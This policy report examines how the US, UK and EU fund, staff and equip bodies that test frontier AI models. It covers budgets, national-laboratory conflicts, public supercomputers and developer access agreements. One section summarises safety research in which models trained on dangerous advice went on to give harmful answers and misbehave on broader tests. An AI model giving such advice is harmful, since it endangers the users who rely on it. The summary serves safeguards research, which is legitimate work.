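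Laboratories may go easy on companies they depend on. A serious finding could delay a model that the laboratory's scientists are waiting for, or make a developer less willing to provide the next one. The department's political leaders also want fast progress. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that companies must be "free to move fast" and work with the laboratories so that the country keeps its lead in AI. An official who thinks speed is the department's priority might hesitate to recommend a delay, even if nobody pressures the testers.

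Close ties also create security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that hackers who try to steal a company's AI secrets from systems it shares with a laboratory could also learn something about nuclear work. The government might then mistake commercial spying for an attack on its nuclear systems and respond too strongly. The paper adds that data moving between laboratories, companies and universities is only as safe as the least secure of them. It recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who uses the laboratories' shared data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also identifies advantages for defence, such as the laboratories' ability to test models on computers built for national security work.

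There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please a developer, but this is weak reassurance because most of the findings are secret. When AISI and OpenAI reported very different results for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could compare the two tests and ask why the results differed, which they could not do with the NNSA's results for Claude.

The conflict is probably least serious for nuclear weapons. Part of the NNSA's job is to stop them from spreading, so it has its own strong reason to find a model that could help someone build one. The conflict is more serious where a laboratory mainly wants the developer's model for research and has no comparable duty to find fault with it. It would also matter more if Congress passed a proposed bill making Energy Department testing mandatory, since a developer could not then choose another examiner.

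Ending the partnerships would be a damaging solution, because the laboratories would lose much of their practical knowledge of the models. It would be less damaging to separate the staff. Those who test a company's model should not work on projects that depend on that company's contributions, and they should report to someone who doesn't run those projects. The 2024 memorandum already helps a little, because the laboratories do not have to negotiate test access with their own suppliers. The departments could also publish which companies support each laboratory that takes part in a test, without revealing anything secret about the test.

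### Britain and the European Union

The UK has similar expertise in separate organisations. The Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and maintains British nuclear warheads, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's work includes chemical and biological defence. When the government gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) its current name in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the defence laboratory. AISI has hired a large technical staff, so it needs laboratories mostly for secret knowledge and specialised facilities.

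The European Commission's AI Office is in a weaker position because the EU has no weapons laboratories of its own, although the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, works on nuclear safety and safeguards. France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, so the AI Office would need help from France or a country outside the EU to test thoroughly whether a model reveals weapons secrets.

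In principle, the AI Office could ask the Americans for help. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Commerce Department helps foreign governments and outside testers contact the Energy Department. The British would find this easier, because a 1958 defence agreement already allows the UK and the United States to exchange information about nuclear weapons. The AI Office has no comparable agreement, so the Americans could probably tell it little more than whether a model had passed.

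## Public computing and budgets for model testing in the United States

CAISI, the US testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. It received the same amount in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but allowed "up to" $10 million for the centre, so Congress did not guarantee the centre the full amount.

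Other sources give larger figures. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes money from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so they differ mainly over whether to count the loan.

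### Staff and equipment

NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026, and its budget does not show how many belong to the centre. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. AISI had just over 100 technical staff, so the centre had roughly 30 if the same ratio holds for technical staff.

The centre's employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to its NIST careers page. Most of the technical posts NIST wants to add would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty". Temporary stints make the pay easier to accept, but the centre has to keep replacing people who know its tests.

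Transformer says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. It also notes that the developers' published cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The difference in resources could explain this, but the centre may also have reported findings that the developers did not publish.

The centre appears to have no large computer of its own. It has looked for companies to host open-weight models, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had enough servers. NIST's equipment budget for AI, quantum science and biotechnology together was only $9.7 million in 2026, and that also has to cover laboratory instruments.

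### What $10 million buys

If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $10 million buys 4 million GPU hours:

$10,000,000 / $2.50 = 4,000,000 GPU hours

4,000,000 / 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 457 chips

The centre could therefore keep about 450 chips running all year if it had no staff. NIST's figures for the new posts imply an average cost of about $200,000 per person, including benefits. Thirty people would cost $6 million, and the remaining $4 million would rent about 180 chips for the year if the centre spent nothing on offices, travel, outside experts or the use of closed models.

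That is enough computing for many ordinary tests. A 100-million-token attempt with a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes under 60 GPU hours, or $150 at this price. Even using 200 chips for a month, enough to retrain all of such a model's weights, would cost about $360,000. The budget is much tighter for work that depends on people. Participants, staff and materials for a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran could cost more than a tenth of the $4 million, and reading agents' records properly could occupy several employees.

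### Requests for more money

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested another $16 million and 34 more posts for the centre, bringing the total to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes an adjustment for inflation. The administration requested this increase even though it proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half.

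Of the new money, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and publishing evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". About $5.1 million of the total would pay for staff and their benefits in the first year, and only $1.8 million for equipment. At an assumed $350,000 per eight-chip server, the equipment money would buy five servers, or 40 chips. Two such servers can hold Mistral Large 4, so the five would make a small but useful private test machine.

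NIST told Congress that the extra money would let the centre publish eight evaluations in 2027 instead of four. The target means little while the White House keeps the centre from publishing, and Congress cannot use it to judge the centre's unpublished work.

Members of both parties want to spend more. In spring 2026, U.S. House members (2026) asked the committees that set agency budgets to fund NIST's AI work fully. In June the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The authorisation would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill.

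Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevented the bill from going above $20 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A larger public budget would make the centre less dependent on companies, though OpenAI's request may also reflect a preference for a testing body it already knows over a less familiar security agency.

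The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but does not mention the centre, so it is unclear how much of that money the centre will get.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets researchers apply for computing they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic research, launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* describes the NAIRR's intended users as researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions.

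During its pilot, the NAIRR combined time on federal supercomputers with companies' cloud credits, datasets and trained models, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Applicants write a short proposal describing the project and the resources it needs. Reviewers match successful projects with a provider, and the researchers receive computing time or credits, not cash. Granted says the NAIRR now allocates resources monthly.

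The pilot's first call, in early 2024, was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects received resources. By September 2025 the NSF counted more than 400 research teams. These totals do not appear to separate safety or evaluation projects from others, such as uses of AI in medicine, so they are a poor guide to how much model testing the NAIRR supports.

On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre for the NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The NSF says the centre will coordinate the providers, run the NAIRR's website and train users.

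The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026), or $7 million a year. It pays for operations and cannot be used to buy computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year. The two sums are not directly comparable because that estimate included the computers. The NAIRR still has to get most of its capacity from other programmes and companies, however.

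"Permanent" here means that the NSF intends to continue the programme. The CREATE AI Act, which House members reintroduced in 2025, would give the programme a firmer basis in law. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the president asked to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027, while the Senate committee would keep it at $8.8 billion.

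The pilot's rules allowed federal agencies to apply, so a federal testing body could in principle use the NAIRR. A monthly application cycle is too slow if testers apply only after a developer has given them a model for a week, but they could apply in advance for computing time to test open-weight models.

Some public machines are large enough to test an open-weight model the size of Mistral Large 4. The NSF-funded DeltaAI at the University of Illinois has about 600 NVIDIA chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, in groups of four. Three groups could just hold the model at one byte per parameter, and four would leave room for the text it processes. However, leading American developers would be unlikely to put an unreleased model's weights on a university machine with hundreds of outside users.

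### White-box access to open models

The NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which received $9 million from the agency in 2024. The service keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines, so researchers can get white-box access without having a computer large enough to run the models. A researcher sends the service a short program that reads or changes a model's activations. The service runs the program on the same machines as the model and returns only the results the researcher asked for.

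The service reduces storage needs because researchers can calculate a result from the activations without downloading all of them. Many people can also share one copy of a model. For a small testing body, the service is a cheap way to learn white-box methods and check whether a probe that works on one model also works on another.

The service also demonstrates part of what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. But its models are open, so it doesn't need to protect their weights. A developer who offered the same service for a closed model would have to prevent testers from reconstructing the weights from the results.

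### The Department of Energy's supercomputers

The Department of Energy owns far more computing power than the NAIRR's university partners do. The table shows its three largest scientific machines as of 2025. A node is one of the servers that make up a supercomputer.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Chip memory per node | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | about 38,000 from AMD | 512 GB | Open science |
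| Aurora | Argonne | about 64,000 from Intel | 768 GB | Open science |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 44,500 from AMD | 512 GB | Classified weapons work |

These machines can run AI models, and the Department of Energy says researchers use Aurora to develop methods for training large ones. Frontier's chips cannot calculate directly in the one-byte number format that developers often use for released models. Testers might therefore convert Mistral Large 4 to two bytes per parameter, which would take 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Four nodes would barely hold that, so testers would probably use five or six of Frontier's more than 9,000 nodes.

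A testing body would find it harder to get the nodes at the right time. INCITE, a yearly competition for large projects, allocates about 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Scientists normally apply between April and June, hear the result in the autumn and start in January. A second yearly competition gives time to projects that matter to the department's missions. The laboratories' directors distribute the rest, roughly a tenth to a fifth, and can decide within weeks. The NNSA controls El Capitan, which outsiders cannot simply apply to use.

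INCITE takes at least six months from application to first use, but testers may have an unreleased model for only days or weeks. Even a quick decision by a laboratory's director could use up most of that time. Testers could solve this by applying in advance for a year of computing time without naming the model, since they know roughly what hardware they will need. Using ten Frontier nodes for a year would take only about 0.1 percent of the machine's capacity.

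Testers given time on the machine would still have to work within its job scheduling. Users submit a job and wait in a queue until enough nodes are free. Operators favour jobs that use thousands of nodes, because only a supercomputer can run them. On Frontier, jobs on fewer than 92 nodes have normally been limited to two hours, though a separate queue allows up to 24. An agent test may need a model to be available continuously for three days. Testers can save the agent's progress and restart the model in a new job, but each restart may mean another wait and another chance of failure.

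Software is another difficulty. Programmers usually write tools for running new models for NVIDIA's chips first, and the versions for AMD and especially Intel chips can come later or run more slowly. Cyber tests also need simulated networks of ordinary computers, which testers usually build with software that requires administrator rights. Operators of shared supercomputers rarely grant those rights. Testers would probably have to host the simulated network elsewhere and connect it to the model, and the operators would need to trust an agent that is trying to break into computers.

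Newer machines may suit testers better. In October 2025 the department announced Equinox, a computer at Argonne with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, planned for use in 2026. Equinox would solve much of the software problem, but testers would still need a guaranteed place in the queue. According to Liu, Darío Gil of the Genesis Mission said in April 2026 that he had been particularly vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, so scientists are likely to compete for the new chips too.

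The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the testing centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, according to Transformer. Moving it there might make it easier for the centre to reserve computing time, but would also put it in a department that relies on AI companies for its research.

### Capacity owned and capacity available

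Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together have about 146,500 main chips. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would rent about 457 chips for a year, or one for every 320 in those machines. After paying 30 staff, it could rent about 180, or one for every 800. These ratios are rough because the chips differ in speed and memory, but the government clearly owns far more computing than its testing centre can afford to rent.

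CAISI also has no known guaranteed share of these machines. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Energy Department promises only its "best effort" to meet requests, while AISI claims priority access to British public computing. If the United States reserved one in every 800 chips in its existing supercomputers for testers, CAISI would have roughly twice the computing it can now afford after paying its staff.

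## Public AI supercomputers in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government has promised its testing body a share of public computing. The American testing centre is not known to have a similar guarantee. The EU has larger machines than Britain, but it does not appear to have reserved any time on them for the officials who supervise AI models.

Britain's public AI supercomputers form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which researchers and smaller companies can use for free. It now consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, pays for most of the AIRR.

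### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened to users in the summer of 2025. That November it ranked 11th among the world's most powerful computers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists 5,444 chips, while the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists 5,448, in 1,362 nodes of four. Bristol's figure is almost certainly right, since 1,362 × 4 = 5,448.

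Each chip is an NVIDIA Grace Hopper, which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip. Bristol lists about 864 gigabytes of memory per node, but more than half of that is the ordinary processors' slower memory. The AI chips have 96 gigabytes each, or 384 per node. Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would barely fit on three nodes, and four would leave room for the text it processes.

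Cambridge's first AIRR machine, Dawn, had just over 1,000 Intel chips and supported more than 350 projects. In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold with AMD's MI355X chips (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The new machine, Zenith, opened in June and replaced Dawn (Cambridge University Hospitals). Its exact specifications were still secret at the launch (BeBeez, 2026).

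Zenith cost less than a sixth as much as Isambard-AI, but it may be more convenient for testing very large open-weight models. Each of Zenith's MI355X chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as one of Isambard's chips. Manufacturers usually put eight MI355Xs in a server, which is enough to hold Mistral Large 4 even at two bytes per parameter. Testers would still need software that runs well on AMD's chips.

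The government plans to expand AIRR from 21 exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion, according to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). An exaflop here means 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Reaching 420 exaflops would take about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, but newer chips are faster, so the real number should be much lower. Isambard-AI reaches 21 exaflops only when it calculates with one-byte numbers, and many recent chips can go faster still with half-byte numbers. If the government counted half-byte operations, it could reach its target with less than a twentyfold increase in useful computing.

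Much of the growth will come late, because yearly spending is not due to pass £300 million until 2029. Some of the added capacity will be rented. In December 2025 DSIT began consulting suppliers about a cloud contract worth up to £250 million and lasting up to four years, according to its *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025). A cloud service could give testers newer chips sooner than a new supercomputer would.

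### Who gets time on the British machines

*Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, published by Isambard, describes three routes through which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, awards time on Isambard-AI. A separate government fund, Sovereign AI, gives time to start-ups. The last column of the table shows how many chips the largest award could keep running for the whole period.

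| Route | Intended users | GPU hours | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | up to 10,000 | up to 3 months | about 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | up to 3 months | about 9 |
| AI Open Access | AI-for-science projects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 160 for a year, or 320 for six months |
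| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | up to 1 million | assumed to be a year | 114 |

The whole machine has about 48 million GPU hours a year, if it never stops for maintenance:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU hours

The largest award, 1.4 million hours, is therefore 2.9 percent of the hours the machine can provide in a year. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used above for the American centre, the award would be worth $3.5 million, about a third of that centre's annual budget.

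Applicants for the large awards each review up to five rival proposals, and UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. It allocates computing hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier while hours remain, and it can use a partial lottery in both. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery as the priority subjects. An independent group would have trouble fitting a study of an open-weight model's dangers under any of these subjects.

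AI safety was more prominent in the early plans. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), presented in April 2024, included a draft of the access principles that listed "AI safety and understanding" among the strategic research the machine should support. The later calls dropped the heading, perhaps because AISI was to have its own hours. Some safety work is still accepted, and Bristol mentions a project on how easily someone can corrupt AI agents.

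The smallest route, a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours, would be enough for a serious test of an open-weight model. It could keep Mistral Large 4 running on four nodes for 26 days. At the earlier estimate of under 60 GPU hours per attempt, that would cover more than 160 attempts of 100 million tokens each. With such an award, an outside group could repeat much of a government's work on an open-weight model if it had suitable tasks.

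Start-ups get far more computing time. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists six companies that the fund chose to receive computing time in its first round, and another in which it invested. If all six received the full million hours, they would use 13 percent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* includes "trust & assurance" among the fund's focus areas, so a company that builds tests for AI models could qualify. But the fund wants British companies to grow, so it will judge such a company mainly on its prospects.

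### AISI's hours and budget

AISI does not have to compete for any of these awards. In November 2023, the UK government promised priority access to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The July 2025 roadmap guaranteed AISI a dedicated track for evaluating models, red-teaming and studying frontier risks. AISI decides how to use the hours. If it suddenly needs more, DSIT and UKRI can pause other users' access to make room for urgent national work.

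The government has not published the size of AISI's share of Isambard-AI. One percent of the machine is about 54 chips, so a 3.3 percent share would match the 180 chips that the American centre could rent after paying its staff. AISI's share could plausibly be that size, but it could also be far smaller or larger.

The one official-sounding figure, AISI's claim to priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of compute, is of little help because it far exceeds anything Britain has built so far. UKRI expects total investment in the Bristol and Cambridge clusters to exceed £350 million by 2030, which is less than a quarter of £1.5 billion. Most of the sum must therefore refer to machines that the government has yet to build or rent.

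AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26 and is due to get £60 million in each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025). This fits the Associated Press's statement that the American centre has about an eighth as much. The department describes AISI's funding as enough "to maintain current operations". The budget is due to fall by 9 percent in 2026/27, and if prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

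AISI's flat budget is a problem because its tests keep getting longer. It raised its token limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, and harder tasks will need more. Free hours on Isambard-AI save AISI money only on models it can run there. It still has to pay for the ordinary servers that host its simulated networks, and for closed models by the token unless the developer gives it free use. The published plan does not show how the £60 million is divided among salaries, cloud services and model use.

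DSIT has also issued a tender notice offering £5 million for outside research and evaluations that support AISI's work. Separately, the UK government announced £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon for researchers who receive grants from the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI leads. These credits are not part of AISI's own computing and do not support its examinations of new models.

According to DSIT (2026), AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by July 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers. The department does not say how many of these tests used a public supercomputer. Most of the models were probably closed, and AISI would have accessed those through a connection to the developer.

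### Safeguards research on Isambard-AI

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, September 2026) gives a better idea of what AISI uses the machine for. The team trained open-weight models with about 30 billion, 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, and thanked AISI for access to Isambard-AI. Most of the team came from Geodesic Research, with one co-author at AISI and one at OpenAI.

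The same training examples often teach a model both something useful and something harmful, and developers cannot always separate the two. To address this, the team invented a token with no prior meaning and trained the models on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belongs only where the token appears. It then trained them on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the instructions, and tested them without it. If the method worked, the models would lose the dangerous habits but keep harmless ones, such as answering in German.

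The method partly worked. The 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice in 21 percent of answers, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same instructions but had not read the documents. Misbehaviour on six broader tests was also lower, at 17 percent compared with 41 percent. But the results did not carry over reliably to the other two model sizes, and instructions similar to those used in training brought some of the bad behaviour back. A much simpler existing method, which just tells the model during training that it is supposed to give harmful advice, reduced dangerous advice more and did about as well on the broader tests.

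The negative results are useful to a government because a developer may present such a method as a safeguard. To get them, the team had to retrain a large model, which customers of a closed model cannot do. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, retraining all the weights of the 120-billion-parameter model takes at least 20 of Isambard's chips, and a 550-billion-parameter model would take at least 92. Few universities could spare that many, but Isambard-AI could run dozens of such projects at once.

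Public machines are best suited to this kind of work. The AI Security Institute considers two techniques especially important for managing the risks of open-weight models: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and auditing the model with full access before release. Researchers can study the first only by training models with and without the material, and the second requires the weights. Isambard-AI also has nearly 25 petabytes of storage. If all of it were free, it could hold the activations for about 20 billion tokens, at the 1.2 megabytes per token estimated earlier for a 60-layer model.

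Using Isambard-AI takes some engineering. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes an ordinary research project that used 700 GPU hours on the first phase of Isambard-AI, 500 on a machine in Birmingham and 2,500 on Microsoft's commercial cloud. Because Isambard-AI has only four chips per node, the project had to spread its training over six nodes, which made it less efficient. The full machine also has four chips per node, but the first phase had only 168 chips in total, so the project is little guide to how long users wait today.

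### Tests that need other machines

Isambard-AI cannot help much with a testing body's main task, examining unreleased closed models, because those models stay on the developer's chips. AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 despite having guaranteed time on Isambard-AI, the UK's largest computer.

Even a willing developer would examine the machine's security closely. Its designers planned for state-backed hackers and corporate spies, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024). *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting design, in which users enter through a locked-down gateway with a short-lived pass and administrators use an entirely separate route. Nobody has administrator rights over every part of the system. An outside company watches for attacks day and night, and staff can cut off a single user or the whole gateway.

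These are strong defences for a university computer, but the machine has to serve researchers across the country and runs their programs directly on the hardware for speed. A commercial cloud can put each customer in a separate virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that hides the real hardware. Alam and colleagues say that supercomputers of this kind cannot readily do this. A developer whose model weights are worth billions would probably want part of the machine to itself.

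Isambard-AI can be used only for work at OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three levels of secrecy. Tests that draw on more secret knowledge must therefore run elsewhere, and the government has published little about where.

Cyber ranges are a poor fit too. Isambard-AI's CPUs use the ARM design, while most office computers and servers use x86. A simulated company network with typical business software would run slowly on ARM processors or not at all. AISI could host the network on rented x86 servers and run an open-weight model as the attacker on Isambard-AI, but Isambard-AI's operators would then have to let an attacking agent send commands out of their system.

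After a test of a closed model, a public machine can still help: an open-weight model on Isambard-AI could screen the agents' records without sending them to any AI company. If each of AISI's 355 cyber runs produced 400,000 tokens of records, the total would be about 142 million tokens. By the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4, reading them all once would take less than 100 GPU hours. Experts would then need to check only the passages the model flagged and a sample of the rest.

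### EuroHPC and its machines

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, European countries and industry that dates from 2018. The table shows its four largest machines as of late 2025.

| Machine | Country | Main chips | Chip memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 from NVIDIA | 384 GB |
| Leonardo | Italy | about 13,800 from NVIDIA | 256 GB |
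| LUMI | Finland | about 11,900 from AMD | 512 GB |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | about 4,500 from NVIDIA | 256 GB |

Any of these supercomputers could hold Mistral Large 4 on a few nodes. JUPITER has more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI, of the same type, which provide about 210 million GPU hours a year. EuroHPC controls roughly half of that time, in line with its share of the cost, and Germany controls the rest. EuroHPC's half is more than twice the yearly capacity of Isambard-AI. Britain belongs to EuroHPC, so British researchers can apply for some of its programmes.

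Scientists apply for computing time through calls for proposals, which experts review, and the largest awards can take months. In 2024 the EU added "AI factories", centres that combine an AI supercomputer with training, data and technical help. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by October 2025. They exist mainly for start-ups and smaller companies, which can get free computing time to develop new products. Requests for up to 50,000 GPU hours go through a fast procedure intended to give an answer within days, which is quick enough for someone testing a new open-weight model.

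The regulation on AI factories lists testing and evaluating large models among their purposes. This mostly means companies testing their own products, and such tests give the AI Office no independent evidence.

The planned gigafactories are much larger. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It raised the number to as many as five in its AI Continent Action Plan that April, and in early 2026 the EU changed EuroHPC's founding regulation to allow them. Private investors are expected to pay most of the cost, and the EU is to receive computing time in return for its contribution. One percent of a single gigafactory would be about 1,000 chips, far more than the AI Office would need to run open-weight models. Setting such a share aside would be easiest in the contracts, before the owners promise the capacity to customers.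 However, the sites are meant for training very large models and will take years to build.

EuroHPC's access rules do not appear to reserve time for the AI Office or for anyone who tests AI models on its behalf, but they allow direct access for strategic European projects, without the usual competition. EuroHPC has used this route for Destination Earth, a detailed computer model of the planet. The Commission could presumably request the same access for testing AI models, so priorities seem to be a bigger obstacle than the law.

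### The AI Office's staff and contracts

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That total includes lawyers, policy officers, economists and assistants, so it is not directly comparable to AISI's 100 or more technical staff. Many of the office's staff promote the use of AI or manage research funding, and one of its several units is responsible for AI safety.

The office can call on three groups outside its own staff. The Joint Research Centre helps it develop methods for assessing models and has its own modest computing platform. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can warn it about a dangerous model, but its members have other jobs and no shared laboratory. The office can also use contractors, and the EU AI Act allows it to appoint them to examine a model.

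In 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. Contractors were to model the risks, build tests and keep watching for changes.

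The whole sum is about an eighth of what AISI gets in a year. Split evenly, it comes to €1.5 million per lot, which would pay for a good set of biology questions with expert marking but might not cover a laboratory trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues needed about 500 participants to detect a doubling of novices' success. At the same attendance and the assumed $20 an hour, paying them would cost nearly $1.5 million, or about €1.3 million, before laboratory and staff costs.

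JUPITER costs about €500 million, including several years of operation, which is more than 50 times as much as the six lots together. European science would need JUPITER even if nobody tested AI models. But an additional €9 million for testers would help the AI Office more than another machine to which it has no assured access.

A contractor that needs chips could apply to an AI factory like any other company, but that access is meant for innovators, and the AI Office could not guarantee computing time when it commissioned the work. Contractors that only query a closed model over the internet don't have this problem, since the developer supplies the chips.

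### What testers would need besides the machine

Governments often present supercomputers as a source of national independence in AI. For checking frontier models, the hours are the cheapest part. Suppose a testing body reserved 64 chips for a whole year, enough for four copies of Mistral Large 4 with 16 chips each:

64 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 561,000 GPU hours

That is 1.2 percent of Isambard-AI or 0.3 percent of JUPITER, and would cost about $1.4 million to rent. The testers would need it as a standing reservation, because an agent that runs for three days cannot keep rejoining a queue. Williams and Alam's slides listed reservations among the options planned for Isambard-AI. AISI's dedicated track may already provide a standing reservation, but the AI Office would have to ask EuroHPC for one.

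The reservation is of little use without engineers to get each new model working across several nodes, connect it to the test environment, and find out whether a bad score comes from the model or the set-up. AISI has such engineers. The AI Office could hire them or add the work to its contracts. NIST expects to pay $200,000 a year for an average new post. At that rate, seven engineers would cost as much as the 64 chips, though European salaries are usually lower.

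Security is a harder problem. Sensitive tests would require a closed section for the reserved chips, with its own storage, network and cleared administrators. This is awkward to add to a university machine already in use. For secret work, a separate small computer is better, and 64 chips fit into a few racks. The AI Office would also have to deal with its staff, the host country's operators and the contractors possibly holding clearances from different governments.

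Public supercomputers do not give testers a closed model's weights, and more computing power cannot replace them. A developer that already serves the model from its own data centre has little reason to send a copy to Bristol or to JUPITER in Jülich. A secure section with its own engineers would at least answer the objection that the government has nowhere safe to put it. Until a developer agrees to share the weights or a law forces it to, a state can use a public supercomputer to examine only open-weight models thoroughly, and these are about four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability.

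## Voluntary access agreements between developers and governments

AISI and CAISI can test unreleased closed models because developers let them. The arrangement began in June 2023, when the British government announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised it early or priority access to their models. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that outside experts would help test their systems before release. Neither promise specified how much access testers would get or for how long.

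Developers were slow to act on these promises. By spring 2024, Google DeepMind appeared to be the only leading developer that said it had given outside testers a model before release, and it had kept the safety filters on and not allowed fine-tuning. In June, Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart under a partnership the two had signed in April, according to MeriTalk.

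### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their release and providing for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

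OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The day before, California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. Altman may well have believed in federal testing for its own sake, but the voluntary federal agreement also gave OpenAI a convenient argument against a binding state law.

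In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither side appears to have published either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre gained or lost rights.

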